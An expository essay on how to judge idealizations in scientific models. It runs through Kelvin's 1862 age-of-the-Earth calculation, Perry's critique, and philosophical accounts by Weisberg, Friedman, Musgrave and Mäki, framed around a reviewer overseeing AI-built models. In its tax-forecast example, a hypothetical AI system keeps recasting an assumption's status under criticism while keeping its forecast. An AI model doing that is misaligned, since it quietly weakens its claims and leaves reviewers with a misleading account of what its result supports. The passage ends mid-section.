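# Judging whether an AI system chose defensible idealizations in a scientific model

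## Idealization in a scientific model, with Kelvin's age of the Earth as the example

A scientific model is a simplified representation of some part of the world. People build models to work out things they cannot observe directly, such as how a bridge will behave in a gale or how old a planet is. Every model leaves features out, and most also include assumptions that the modeler knows are false. AI systems now build models on request and choose the simplifications themselves, so anyone using the result has to judge whether those choices were reasonable. Philosophers of science have studied such choices for decades, and Kelvin's 1862 calculation of the Earth's age illustrates most of the issues they raise.

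In April 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, read a paper on the age of the Earth to the Royal Society of Edinburgh. Wherever anyone had measured it, the temperature underground rose with depth, which meant that the Earth was losing heat. If the Earth had started hot and cooled ever since, the steepness of that rise should show how long it had been cooling. *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862) put the answer at about 98 million years, with limits of 20 million and 400 million. Geologists now know that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's mathematics was correct and his measurements were decent, but his model described a different kind of body from the Earth.

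### The target and its substitute

The *target* of a model is the real system that the modeler wants to learn about. Kelvin's target was the Earth, specifically the temperature of its outer layers since they solidified. He used the theory of heat conduction that Joseph Fourier had published in 1822. Fourier's theory has simple solutions only for simple bodies, so Kelvin replaced the Earth with a solid block that extends to infinity in all directions. An imaginary flat plane through the middle of the block represents the Earth's surface. At the start, the block has one uniform temperature on one side of the plane and a lower uniform temperature on the other. The plane then always stays at the average of the two, so the hot half of the block behaves like a hot body whose surface is kept at a constant, lower temperature.

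This block leaves out some features of the Earth, such as the oceans and the magnetic field. Leaving out a feature without saying anything false about it is *abstraction*. Kelvin also made assumptions that he knew were false of the Earth. The block is flat and infinite, its rock is uniform, and its surface temperature drops by thousands of degrees in an instant. A deliberately false assumption about the target is an *idealization*. Philosophers commonly sort idealizations into three kinds, according to the reason for making them.

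The two are not always easy to tell apart. Kelvin's equation seems only to leave out heat produced inside the Earth, but omitting a heat source from an equation for temperature is the same as setting it to zero. The answer may depend on that value, so the omission amounts to a claim that the Earth produces no heat. Kelvin recognized this. He considered whether slow chemical combination deep underground might be supplying the heat, judged it extremely improbable, and treated the Earth as a warm, inert body that only cools.

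An *approximation* is an inexact description of the target or an inexact solution of the model's equations. Kelvin described the target inexactly when he took temperature to rise by one degree Fahrenheit for every 50 feet of depth. This was a rough mean of reported values, which ranged from one degree in 15 feet to one degree in 110. He also solved the equations inexactly by rounding a square root, which did no harm.

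In *Approximation and Idealization*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2012) uses "approximation" for an inexact description of the target itself and "idealization" for a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. One of his examples is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium. Its speed after time t is (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the friction. Written as a series, this is gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − … Early in the fall, the first term is close enough. Using v = gt to describe the body in the medium is then an approximation, because the formula is slightly wrong for that body. An idealization would introduce another body, falling in a vacuum, for which v = gt is exactly right.

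The drawback of bringing in another object is that all its other properties come with it. In Norton's example, a clay brick is a good substitute for a wooden block if the question is how the block stacks, but not if the question is how it floats. Some good approximations also have no suitable object that matches them. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched along one axis into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. If it is stretched without limit, it becomes an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. So 2.36 is an excellent approximation for long ellipsoids, but a modeler who replaces them with the infinite cylinder gets the wrong ratio for all of them.

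Norton applies the word "idealization" to the whole substitute system, which for Kelvin would be the infinite block. Modelers more often apply it to the separate assumptions that specify the system, such as flatness or uniform rock. The two usages are compatible, but separate assumptions are easier for a reviewer to work with, since the reviewer can accept one and reject another. Norton's usage is still useful because a substitute system can't be judged only by the size of its error, as an approximation can. The reviewer also has to ask whether the system resembles the target in the respect that matters, which can't be determined from the size of the error in the inputs.

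### The calculation

Fourier had shown that temperature in a solid obeys a diffusion equation. The rate at which the temperature changes at a point is proportional to the curvature of the temperature profile there, and the constant of proportionality, κ, is the thermal diffusivity of the material. It measures how quickly differences in temperature even out. For Kelvin's block, with an initial temperature T above that of the surface, the rise of temperature per unit of depth at depth x and time t is

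T/√(πκt) × e^(−x²/4κt).

At the surface x is zero and the exponential factor is 1, so the surface gradient G equals T/√(πκt). The gradient is steep at first and flattens as the cooled layer thickens. Solving for the time gives

t = T²/(πκG²).

Kelvin took 7,000 °F for T because this was roughly what people assumed for the temperature of melting rock. He took 1/50 °F per foot for G and, from measurements on rocks near Edinburgh, 400 square feet per year for κ. The formula then gives 49,000,000 divided by 0.503, which is 97.5 million years. *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* gives 98 million, probably because of the rounded square root. In metric units the inputs are about 3,900 °C, 36 °C per kilometer and 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ square meters per second, and these rounded values give 99 million years.

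The estimated age is sensitive to T and G because both are squared. Kelvin noted that an initial temperature of 10,000 °F, which he thought extremely high, would double the age to 200 million years. The lowest reported gradient, with the other inputs at their central values, would raise it to about 470 million years, not far from his stated limit of 400 million.

*Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (England, Molnar and Richter, 2007) examines whether Kelvin's inputs caused his error. It lists the same initial temperature and mean temperature gradient as his 1862 paper, but gives his range as 24 million to 400 million years, where the 1862 paper has 20 million to 400 million. It then repeats his calculation with the best modern values and still gets an age between 24 million and 96 million years. Better measurements narrow the range but leave the answer too low by a factor of at least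 about fifty.

Kelvin checked several of his idealizations, and the checks are good. He concluded that he could neglect the Earth's curvature because, after a billion years of cooling, the temperature gradient at a depth of 568 miles would be only 1/270 of its value at the surface. All the appreciable cooling therefore happens in a shell that is thin compared with a globe 8,000 miles across. He also assumed that the surface chilled instantaneously, which no natural process could produce. He argued that molten rock in the open air crusts over and becomes cool enough to walk on within weeks at most, so after a year the Earth would be in practically the same state as if the chilling had been instantaneous. Both assumptions are false but harmless for this purpose. Kelvin was also frank about what he did not know. Differences among the three Edinburgh rocks alone could nearly halve the estimate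 or raise it by more than half, and nobody had good data on how very hot rock conducts heat.

Heat conduction is slow, and the time it takes grows with the square of the distance. After 100 million years in Kelvin's model, the temperature gradient about 120 km down is still roughly a third of its surface value, and at 240 km it is less than a fiftieth. Nearly all the heat that has escaped came from the outermost couple of hundred kilometers, and the rest of the planet is almost as hot as it was at the start.

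### Perry's objection

John Perry, an engineer who had once worked as Kelvin's assistant, examined the cooling argument in 1890 and pronounced its assumptions, data and mathematics perfectly sound, according to Burchfield (1975), in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*. He decided that he had a duty to look again after Lord Salisbury, in an 1894 address to the British Association, used Kelvin's result against the evidence of geologists and biologists. Perry had always told friends that it was hopeless to expect an error of calculation from Kelvin, and this time he examined the assumptions instead, first in private letters and then, in January 1895, in the journal *Nature*.

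Perry argued that the cooled layer need not keep thickening. If heat travels more easily in the deep interior than near the surface, the interior keeps resupplying the base of the outer layer with heat, the surface gradient stays steep for much longer, and a steep gradient no longer implies a young Earth. Perry found that an internal conductivity ten times that of the crust would multiply Kelvin's age by 56. He considered several mechanisms, the most important of which was convection, the circulation of hot material itself. England and colleagues work through the simplest case, a solid lid 50 km thick over a perfectly convecting fluid, using modern values for the diffusivity and freezing point of mantle rock. In this case, the measured gradients are compatible with any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

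The following derivation is a simplified reconstruction and not Perry's own working. Let stirring keep the whole interior at a single temperature, Tᵢ above that of the surface, and let the lid, of thickness L, carry heat by conduction alone. A lid of 50 km settles down in a time of order L²/κ, here about 70 million years, after which the temperature falls in a straight line from its base to its top. The gradient in the lid is then Tᵢ/L. Heat leaves through the Earth's surface, of area 4πR², and comes out of the heat stored in its whole volume, 4πR³/3. Setting the loss equal to the drop in stored heat gives

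dTᵢ/dt = −(3κ/RL) Tᵢ.

The interior therefore cools exponentially from its starting temperature T. The gradient measured today fixes its present temperature at GL, and solving for the time gives

t = (RL/3κ) ln(T/GL).

With an Earth radius R of 6,371 km, a lid 50 km thick and Kelvin's values for everything else, the factor multiplying the logarithm is 2.8 billion years. The logarithm, ln(3,900/1,800), is 0.77. The age is therefore about 2.2 billion years, more than twenty times Kelvin's figure from the same measurements.

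The choice of 50 km matters little as long as the lid is thin, since any thickness from 20 to 50 km gives an age between 1.9 and 2.2 billion years. At 100 km, however, the formula gives only about 450 million years, and beyond 108 km no age fits, because even the original temperature could not produce so steep a gradient across so thick a layer. The reconstruction also has its own idealizations, since it treats the stirring as perfect, the lid as constant in thickness, and the iron core as rock. It would be a poor way to date the Earth, but it shows that Kelvin's data do not exclude an age of billions of years.

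Perry knew that real stirring would be imperfect, and he then modeled the interior as a solid that conducts heat unusually well. He again got an age of several billion years. Full calculations of convection in the mantle, the thick layer of rock between crust and core, became possible only with computers, and England and colleagues report that these calculations support Perry's result.

The two models differ so much because they draw on different stores of heat. Kelvin's block contains an infinite amount but can release only what lies near the surface, while Perry's Earth has a finite amount and can use all of it. *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, in Physics Today, divides the planet's total heat content by its total heat output and gets around 10 billion years on current numbers. Kelvin's own inputs give about 6 billion. He had what he needed to notice the discrepancy, because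 in 1865 Kelvin, then still named Thomson, had used a heat budget for the whole planet in *The "Doctrine of Uniformity" in Geology Briefly Refuted* to argue that the Earth could not have been losing heat at anything like the present rate for 20 billion years. In Norton's terms, the infinite block was a good substitute for a solid Earth near its surface but a very bad one for an Earth whose deep heat can get out.

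### Why Kelvin thought the interior was rigid

Kelvin considered convection in his 1862 paper, explaining that currents in a molten Earth would govern its temperature because conduction is extremely slow by comparison. He justified leaving convection out of the later cooling by claiming that the Earth had become solid all the way through, or at least to a great depth, before its surface began to cool.

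Kelvin had two arguments for that. First, Gustav Bischof had found by experiment that molten granite, slate and trachyte (a volcanic rock) shrink by about 20 percent when they freeze. A crust that formed on a molten Earth would therefore be denser than the liquid below it, and would crack and sink. Fresh crust would form and sink in turn, until the fragments had built up a solid framework from below. On this account, the surface could start to cool for good only when the whole body, or a very thick outer layer, had frozen at its melting temperature, which is the starting condition the mathematics requires. Second, the tidal pull of the Moon and Sun acts on the solid Earth as well as on the sea, and a thin shell over a liquid would yield to it far more than the Earth does. Kelvin concluded that the Earth as a whole is more rigid than a globe of glass, and probably more rigid than one of steel.

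Kelvin assumed that the Earth began as a liquid, then used the mathematics of a solid. He raised this problem himself in 1862 and answered it with the sinking crust. *Religious assumptions in Lord Kelvin's estimates of the Earth's age* (2011), a historical article, charges him with a contradiction that he never admitted. That seems too harsh, because even if his reply was mistaken, he did not hide the problem.

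The tidal argument is also correct, but only on the timescale of tides. The mantle is about as stiff as steel when tides flex it over hours and days, whereas the cooling calculation covers a hundred million years. Perry saw this gap and explained it using one of Kelvin's own demonstrations. Kelvin liked to lay a slab of shoemaker's wax over floating corks and set bullets on top. No change is visible at first, but within a year the bullets sink through the wax and the corks rise through it. "I know that solid rock is not like cobbler's wax," Perry wrote, but a billion years is a long time and the forces are great. He told Kelvin that the calculation really rested on the assumption that a solid Earth cannot change its shape over such a period.

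Material flowing at a speed of κ/L, where κ is its thermal diffusivity, carries heat over a distance L about as fast as conduction does. For a distance of 100 km, that speed is roughly 0.4 millimeters a year, which is too slow for any observation of the tides to rule out.

Kelvin's rigid interior was not an idealization in the strict sense of a deliberate falsehood. He knew that uniform rock was a convenient falsehood, but he believed that the Earth was solid and argued for it at length. He did not argue that a solid does not flow; that assumption came with his choice of equation. The difference matters for judging Kelvin, but it matters less for deciding whether to use his result, because a convenient falsehood and a sincere mistake look the same in the mathematics.

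### How Kelvin answered

Before the letters reached print, Perry asked the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait, a close ally of Kelvin's, how to convince him. Tait conceded that the new calculations would be right if the conditions behind them were. But he asked why anyone should prefer Perry's conditions to Kelvin's when no data existed to test either, and what the point of the exercise was. These were fair questions, and Perry could answer that Kelvin had announced an upper limit. An estimate needs only one plausible set of assumptions, but a limit has to hold under every set that the evidence allows. To refute the limit, Perry had to show only that his conditions were possible, not that they were true.

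Burchfield recounts that Kelvin conceded in his private answer that, on the evidence of underground heat alone, the upper limit might have to be raised from 400 million to 4 billion years. Kelvin then argued from the age of the Sun instead. Physicists knew of no source for sunlight except the gravitational energy that the Sun had released as it formed, and Kelvin calculated that this could last 100 million years at most. The rough agreement between the two ages had long strengthened his confidence in both. Both were wrong, for unrelated reasons. His age for the Sun was wrong because the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody then suspected.

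Kelvin conceded nothing in public. His reply of March 1895, reproduced in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, addresses Perry's suggestion that rock conducts better when it is hot. Perry had used a 75 percent increase in conductivity for every 100 °C. Kelvin cited new measurements by Robert Weber that showed practically no change for basalt and marble, and a decrease of 19 to 44 percent for quartz, anhydrite and rock salt. He also pointed out a mistake in Perry's mathematics. Perry had treated the better-conducting rock as if it began abruptly at a shallow depth, which exaggerates the effect if conductivity rises gradually with temperature. Perry gave a more general solution in the second letter in *On the Age of the Earth* (1895), and in one example the corrected age was less than a third of what the first formula had given.

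So Kelvin rightly won the exchange about conductivity. He then lowered his own estimate, because new laboratory work put the melting point of a typical basalt near 1,200 °C, far below the 3,900 °C he had assumed. After allowing for pressure, he arrived at a figure close to the 24 million years that the American geologist Clarence King had calculated. Kelvin did not mention convection in his reply. The better data moved his estimate further from the truth because he put them into the same model as before.

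### Why radioactivity was not the flaw

The usual explanation for Kelvin's failure is instead that he did not know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, and that its discovery destroyed his argument. This explanation goes back to Ernest Rutherford, who lectured on the subject at the Royal Institution in 1904 with Kelvin in the audience. Rutherford used to say that he saw Kelvin glaring at him and saved the situation by remarking that Kelvin had limited the age of the Earth provided that no new source of heat was found.

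England and colleagues show that the missing heat source does not explain Kelvin's error, because including it in his calculation would not change the answer substantially. Radioactive decay inside the Earth produces about 2 × 10¹³ watts, roughly half of all the heat now flowing out. But that heat arises throughout a mantle 2,900 km thick, and in 100 million years conduction can bring heat to the surface from only the outer 100 km or so, about 5 percent of the mantle's volume. On those figures, radioactivity would supply about 2.5 percent of the heat arriving at the surface, and correcting for it would raise Kelvin's 98 million years to about 103 million. They say that a more careful calculation, using the actual distribution of the radioactive elements, supports this simple argument. They make the same case for specialists in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth*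 (2007).

Criss and Hofmeister take a minority position in *Conductive cooling of spherical bodies with emphasis on the Earth*. They argue that radioactive elements concentrated toward the top of the planet would produce a temperature profile that prevents convection in the lower mantle. If they were right, radioactive heat would probably be a larger part of the explanation, but Kelvin's estimate would still be wrong, because radiometric dating of rocks rules it out.

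The mistaken story matters because it makes Kelvin's error look like bad luck. Nobody in 1862 could have known about radioactivity, but a reviewer could have asked whether rock flows over millions of years. Perry did ask, relying on evidence Kelvin also had, since anyone could see that mine passages slowly close up and that strata fold.

### The overseer's position

Suppose someone gives an AI system Kelvin's question and data, and it returns the formula for the infinite block, a correct derivation, code that runs, and an age of 98 million years. The *overseer* is the person or automated reviewer who must decide whether to rely on that model. The overseer has to ask whether each assumption is defensible, meaning that a competent modeler could justify it for the stated purpose on the evidence available at the time. Checking the algebra line by line will not answer that question, and neither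 will better measurements. People disagree about whether an indefensible assumption is a different kind of error from a slip in the algebra, but the usual checks for slips will not find it.

Whether an idealization is defensible depends on the model's purpose. Kelvin's assumption of a uniform slab cooling by conduction made his estimate of the Earth's age badly wrong, but geophysicists still use his formula for the ocean floor. New floor forms hot at volcanic ridges, then cools and shrinks as it moves away. The formula, combined with this shrinkage, explains the measured depth of most of the seabed. It fails near the ridges, where circulating water carries off heat, and for floor older than 80 or 90 million years.

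For thirty years Kelvin's contemporaries were in the overseer's position, and their record is not encouraging. Burchfield describes geologists who were sure that the answer was wrong, though few could show where the physics failed. Archibald Geikie told the British Association in 1892 that the physicists must have assumed or overlooked something that spoiled their conclusion, but he admitted that he could not say what. In 1878 Mellard Reade objected that too much of the whole argument was mere assumption, including the Earth's solidity and its molten origin. He showed that small changes in the assumed conditions could move the result anywhere from 25 million to 1.6 billion years, and he concluded that the method could set no reliable limit. Yet by 1893 he had accepted an age of 100 million years on geological evidence. Osmond Fisher, a clergyman and geophysicist, came closest to finding the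 flaw. From 1881 he argued that a thin crust lies over a yielding layer, which would make Kelvin's limit invalid. He never calculated an age of his own, and when he criticized Clarence King's calculation for assuming a solid Earth, two of King's supporters rebutted him at once. By 1893, however, most geologists sided with Fisher.

Meanwhile, the people best able to follow the mathematics had mostly stopped examining its simplifying assumptions. Schoolboys worked through the calculation as an exercise, and even Perry had approved the assumptions in 1890. The biologists who welcomed his conclusion five years later freely admitted that they could not follow his argument. Judging the model took someone who understood the equation and also had a reason to doubt the answer, and for a long time nobody met both conditions.

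Kelvin's 98 million years seems defensible as an estimate for 1862. He had evidence for a solid Earth, gave wide margins, and said that he was very ignorant of how hot rock behaves. It was much less defensible as a limit that geologists had to obey, and after Perry's letters it was hard to defend at all. Geikie could not quickly get a physicist to rework the problem with a fluid interior, but an overseer today can have an AI system do it in minutes, if someone thinks to ask. But a system that can produce a model can also produce a long, well-informed defense of its assumptions, and such a defense can miss an important question. Kelvin devoted fourteen numbered paragraphs to arguing that the Earth is solid, which is true of the mantle, but none to whether a solid can flow.

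## Kinds of idealization and what justifies each

Kelvin treated the Earth's surface as flat because its curvature hardly affected his answer, but he treated its rock as uniform because that gave him an equation he could solve. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg used reasons like these to sort idealizations into Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealization. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg keep this classification in their review *Idealization* (2014) and stress that each kind has its own justification. Each kind therefore also fails in its own way, so an overseer who doesn't know which justification the modeler has in mind can't tell what would count against the assumption.

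### Galilean idealization

A Galilean idealization is a distortion that a modeler introduces because the undistorted problem is too hard to solve. The name comes from the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who wrote about Galileo's methods in 1985. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall without resistance. He had no vacuum, so he studied falls with as little resistance as he could find and assumed that a fall with none would be much the same.

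On Weisberg's account, the modeler ultimately wants a completely accurate description of the target and should remove distortions as mathematics and computers improve. McMullin seems to have asked for less. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, read him as requiring that theory offer a principled way to remove the distortion, even if nobody has done so yet, because that is the evidence that the simplified model is approximately true. In Norton's example of a body falling through a thin medium, the fuller formula shows that v = gt overstates the speed early in the fall by a fraction of about kt/2. A modeler who knows this can use the simple formula and state its error. Whether every idealization must be removable, even in principle, is disputed, and Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that the standard account of removal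 is itself too idealized.

The weakness of this justification is that it concerns the modeler's limits rather than the target, so it explains why someone simplified the problem but gives no reason to believe the simplified answer. It also stops applying once somebody can solve the fuller problem with reasonable effort, and the simplification then needs a different defense or has to go. An AI system that can write and run a numerical simulation in a few minutes can't use this justification in many cases where a Victorian physicist could, though it still applies in some, since a fuller model may need inputs that nobody has measured. The overseer should ask the modeler what prevented a solution of the fuller problem, and in which direction and roughly how far solving it would move the answer.

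### Minimalist idealization

A minimalist idealization keeps only the causes that make a difference to the result. The modeler does not plan to restore the omitted factors, because the explanation is better without them.

Weisberg and the philosopher Michael Strevens both use Boyle's law as an example. The law holds that the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays constant if the temperature does, and the simplest derivation assumes that gas molecules never collide with each other. Picture a molecule of mass m that bounces between two walls a distance L apart at speed v. It returns to the same wall every 2L/v seconds and delivers a momentum of 2mv each time, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. Adding up all N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives

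PV = Nm⟨v²⟩,

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed in the direction across the box. That average depends only on temperature, and Boyle's law follows.

In ordinary air, however, a molecule travels only about 70 nanometers between collisions, so no molecule crosses a box 10 centimeters wide without colliding. The assumption is therefore far from true, yet for air at ordinary pressures the law is accurate to well within 1 percent. This is because collisions transfer momentum between molecules without changing the total. When a molecule doesn't reach the wall, another molecule, on average, carries its momentum there.

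Strevens's 2009 account of idealization explains why a physicist would state such a falsehood instead of simply not mentioning collisions. On this account, an idealized model has two parts. One contains the difference-makers, the factors without which the result would not have happened as it did. The other contains false statements that mark what does not matter. By setting collisions to zero, the physicist tells the reader that collisions are irrelevant to the pressure. Including them would make the derivation longer without improving the explanation.

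This claim is stronger than the Galilean one and easier to refute, because it fails if anyone shows that the missing factor changes the result. A factor can also be irrelevant to one result and decisive for another. Suppose someone uses the same collision-free gas to calculate how fast a scent spreads through still air. Molecules at room temperature move at hundreds of meters per second, so in the model the scent crosses a meter in a few thousandths of a second. With collisions, diffusion alone takes hours. So the overseer's question is how the modeler knows that the omitted factor makes no difference to this particular result. An appeal to standard practice doesn't answer this, because the practice may come from work on a different quantity.

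### Multiple-models idealization

Sometimes scientists build several contradictory models of the same target and do not expect a single best one to replace them. Weisberg based this kind of idealization on the work of the biologist Richard Levins, who argued in 1966 that modelers must trade some aims off against others. For instance, a model that makes precise predictions about one lake is usually of little use for describing lakes in general. A modeler who wants both precision and generality may therefore need two models with incompatible assumptions.

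Weisberg's example is the US National Weather Service, which forecasts with three models that idealize the atmosphere in different ways. The example fits Levins's argument only loosely, since the forecasters have one main aim, accurate prediction. They keep three models because they have found that three forecast better than one. Both justifications apply to the set of models, so a modeler can't use either to defend one model alone.

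The justification for using several models fails if a single model could serve all the aims, or if the aims never conflicted. The most common failure is probably that nobody has said which model to use for which question. The modeler can then exploit the contradictions between the models by choosing whichever one gives the preferred result. An AI system that returns five models without saying when to trust each leaves its hardest decision to the user. The overseer should ask what each model is for, and why the one behind a given answer is the right one.

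### Friedman's defense of false assumptions

Economists had been arguing about false assumptions for decades before Weisberg's classification. Critics complained that real firms do not calculate how to maximize profit, as standard theory assumes. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman replied that a theory can be judged only by its predictions, and that realistic assumptions are not a virtue. He wrote that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions," because a good theory explains a lot with a little and so has to ignore nearly everything about the cases it covers.

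Friedman's best example is a ball dropped from a roof. The formula s = ½gt² gives the distance a body falls in a vacuum, but air at sea level exerts a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman called it foolish to ask whether 15 is close enough to zero, because only testing the formula on falling objects can answer that. The formula works well for a compact ball but fails badly for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from an airplane at 30,000 feet, even though the air is thinner there. The formula predicts that the ball will fall the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and be moving at 800 feet per second by then, but a baseball would stop accelerating long before it reached that speed.

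Friedman was right that nobody can tell how much harm a false assumption does from how false it is. The collision-free gas example also supports this, but the rest of his argument has serious gaps.

Friedman's argument doesn't distinguish leaving things out from saying false things. To ridicule the demand for realism, Friedman described a "completely realistic" theory of the wheat market, which would have to include the color of every trader's eyes. But leaving out eye color doesn't make a theory false. This is abstraction, which hardly anyone objects to, and it does not show that a theory may misdescribe what it does mention. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, makes this criticism and another about Friedman's vacuum analogy. In the law of falling bodies, assuming a vacuum excludes everything except gravity. The matching assumption about firms is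 that every motive other than profit has zero strength. Profit maximization itself corresponds to gravity, the cause that the theory is about. The fact that physicists may neglect air therefore doesn't show that economists may misdescribe the main cause.

Assumptions that explain nothing can also produce successful predictions. Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, quotes an example from the economist Tony Lawson, in which "all polar bears eat snow" and "all snow-eaters are white" together imply that all polar bears are white. The conclusion is true, but the assumptions don't explain why polar bears are white.

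The most practical difficulty for an overseer is that Friedman's test needs results to compare with the predictions. Kelvin's contemporaries had no independent measurement of the Earth's age, and people often ask for a model because they can't observe the answer. Success with earlier cases helps only if the new case resembles them in the ways that matter. Someone who has dropped a hundred balls and knows only that the formula works will mispredict how a feather falls. To avoid that mistake, they need to examine the assumption and understand why neglecting the air was harmless for the balls.

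Friedman partly admitted this when he wrote that the circumstances in which a formula works are an essential part of the hypothesis. He also wrote that a serious hypothesis typically asserts that some forces matter and others do not. Mäki takes such passages to show that Friedman was less indifferent to truth than his famous line suggests. On that reading, an economist who assumes away a force is claiming that it matters little, and that claim can be false.

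### Musgrave's distinctions and the slide between them

Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, argued that Friedman's position came from failing to distinguish three types of assumption. With a *negligibility assumption*, the modeler claims that some factor's effect on the result is too small to matter. With a *domain assumption*, the modeler restricts the theory to cases where the assumption is true. A *heuristic assumption* is a temporary simplification that helps develop the theory step by step.

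The same sentence can express a negligibility, domain or heuristic assumption. Caamaño Alegre repeats Musgrave's example, "assume that the budget is balanced." An economist who says this may mean that a government deficit would make no detectable difference to the outcome, that the theory covers only governments with balanced budgets, or that the deficit will come in later. Friedman's line is wrong about all three. A negligibility assumption should be true. A heuristic assumption is useful only if the later steps bring the theory closer to the facts. The more unrealistic a domain assumption is, the fewer real cases the theory covers, which makes the theory harder to test and less significant.

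Musgrave also warned that assumptions can change status without anyone noticing. Suppose an AI system forecasts the effect of a tax cut with a model that assumes a balanced budget. A reviewer objects that the country runs a large deficit, and the system answers that the deficit is too small to matter. When the reviewer shows that the deficit changes the forecast considerably, the system says the model is for countries with balanced budgets. The reviewer points out that this country isn't one, and the system then calls the model a useful first approximation.

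Each of these answers might be reasonable, but they support very different uses of the forecast. If the deficit really were negligible, the user could rely on the number. If the model covers only balanced budgets, the number doesn't apply to a country with a deficit. If the model is a first approximation, the number doesn't apply to any country until someone refines the model. A modeler can move from one answer to the next without changing the forecast and without being dishonest, because each move feels like a clarification even though it weakens the original claim.

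An assumption can also change status for good reasons. Newton at first neglected the planets' pull on each other because he thought it was too small to matter. Jupiter's pull on Saturn is about half a percent of the Sun's when the two planets are closest, so leaving it out was reasonable for a rough account of the orbits. As astronomers' observations improved, the omission became a temporary simplification, and Newton began to calculate the disturbances it had left out. The system in the tax example only promised to take that next step. A reviewer can guard against unjustified changes of status by having the modeler write down, next to each assumption and before any criticism, what they are claiming with it.

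Mäki refined Musgrave's scheme with the example of a closed economy, a country with no exports or imports. Musgrave considered a factor negligible if it made no detectable difference, but Mäki ties negligibility to the model's purpose, so a country's trade is negligible if it is too small to matter for that purpose. Mäki's test is usually better, since an effect may be easy to detect and still too small to affect a decision. Mäki also widens the domain assumption into an *applicability* claim, which covers economies that are closed or nearly so, and calls the heuristic assumption an *early-step* assumption, since a later version of the model is expected to relax it. A *tractability* claim is only that the assumption makes the mathematics manageable. Hindriks, in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, defends economists who use tractability assumptions, arguing that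 they still care about truth but often can't solve the problem otherwise.

Each of these is a different claim that might be true, unlike the claim that the economy is closed, which everyone knows to be false. Mäki argues in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling* that this is how a model built on falsehoods can still give true information. The overseer can also check these claims. The labels alone are less helpful because authors use them differently. Fuller (2025), for instance, lists Galilean and tractability assumptions as separate categories, although Weisberg defines a Galilean idealization as one made for tractability.

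Mäki also disagrees with Weisberg about what is being classified. He thinks "minimalist" describes a job that an idealization can do, and that the same idealization may do other jobs as well. In the nineteenth century Johann Heinrich von Thünen imagined a single town on a flat, uniformly fertile plain cut off from the world. Farmers there weigh the cost of land against the cost of transport, and their crops end up in concentric rings around the town. This can be a minimal model, which isolates the effect of distance on land use, or it can be a benchmark. A geographer using it as a benchmark lays the rings over a real region, finds where they don't fit, and explains the misfits by the rivers, hills and other towns that von Thünen left out. The same misfits would count against the model if it were supposed to predict land use there.

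### Models of what could happen

Rohwer and Rice argue that Weisberg's classification leaves out a kind of idealization that is common in biology and probably in economics. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Animals of the same species often fight with restraint, even though an animal that fought all out would seem to win the food or the mate. Biologists at the time commonly explained this restraint by its benefit to the species. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know whether selection among individuals could also produce it.

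In the game, animals meet in pairs over a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which costs C, and C is greater than V. A Dove only displays, and retreats if the other animal attacks. Two Hawks each get (V − C)/2 on average and two Doves each get V/2, while a Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole of V and leaves the Dove nothing. If a fraction x of the population are Hawks, a Hawk can expect

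x(V − C)/2 + (1 − x)V,

and a Dove can expect (1 − x)V/2. The two are equal when x = V/C. With fewer Hawks than that, Hawks do better and increase, and with more they do worse and decline, so the mixture is stable. If an injury costs five times what the resource is worth, a fifth of the animals are Hawks, and only one contest in 25 is a real fight.

Maynard Smith and Price's model assumes an infinite population, asexual reproduction and random pairing, among other things, and no real population fits all of these assumptions. Rohwer and Rice find that none of Weisberg's kinds of idealization fits the model. Maynard Smith and Price needed only one model, so a trade-off between models was not their reason for idealizing. They also did not simplify only to make the problem solvable. A faster computer would give no reason to add detail, because the detail would tie the result to one species when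 the puzzle concerns many. And they did not claim to have found the main causes at work in any actual population.

Strevens could reply that the game captures a general type of cause, selection on individuals, which operates in all these species. Rohwer and Rice answer that no real population undergoes the type of selection in the game, and that populations as varied as these are unlikely to share one set of core causes. They call the missing category *hypothetical pattern idealization*. A modeler who uses it studies an imaginary case to find out whether something could happen. Rohwer and Rice say the result helps people understand the puzzle but does not explain why any particular species fights with restraint.

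Whether this is a fourth kind matters less than they suggest. Mäki covers similar ground by treating "how-possibly" modeling as one more job that idealizations can do. What they describe is still real, and it is easy to misuse because a model of how something could happen looks just like a model of how it did happen.

They may also be too relaxed about impossible assumptions. Infinite populations do not exist, so if restraint could evolve only in an infinite population, the game would show nothing about what individual selection can do in real animals. The result does hold here, because selection pushes a large finite population toward nearly the same mixture. But that takes a further argument, which a modeler who claims that something is possible should be able to supply. An overseer judging such a model should find out whether the user wants to know what could happen or what did happen,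 and whether the result still holds when the impossible assumptions are only nearly true.

### The infinite population in genetics

Geneticists often assume an infinite population, for various reasons. This assumption removes *genetic drift*, the random change in how common a gene variant is when some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. In a population of N breeding individuals, each with two copies of the gene, one generation of drift typically shifts a variant's frequency p by about √(p(1 − p)/2N), which shrinks toward zero as N grows.

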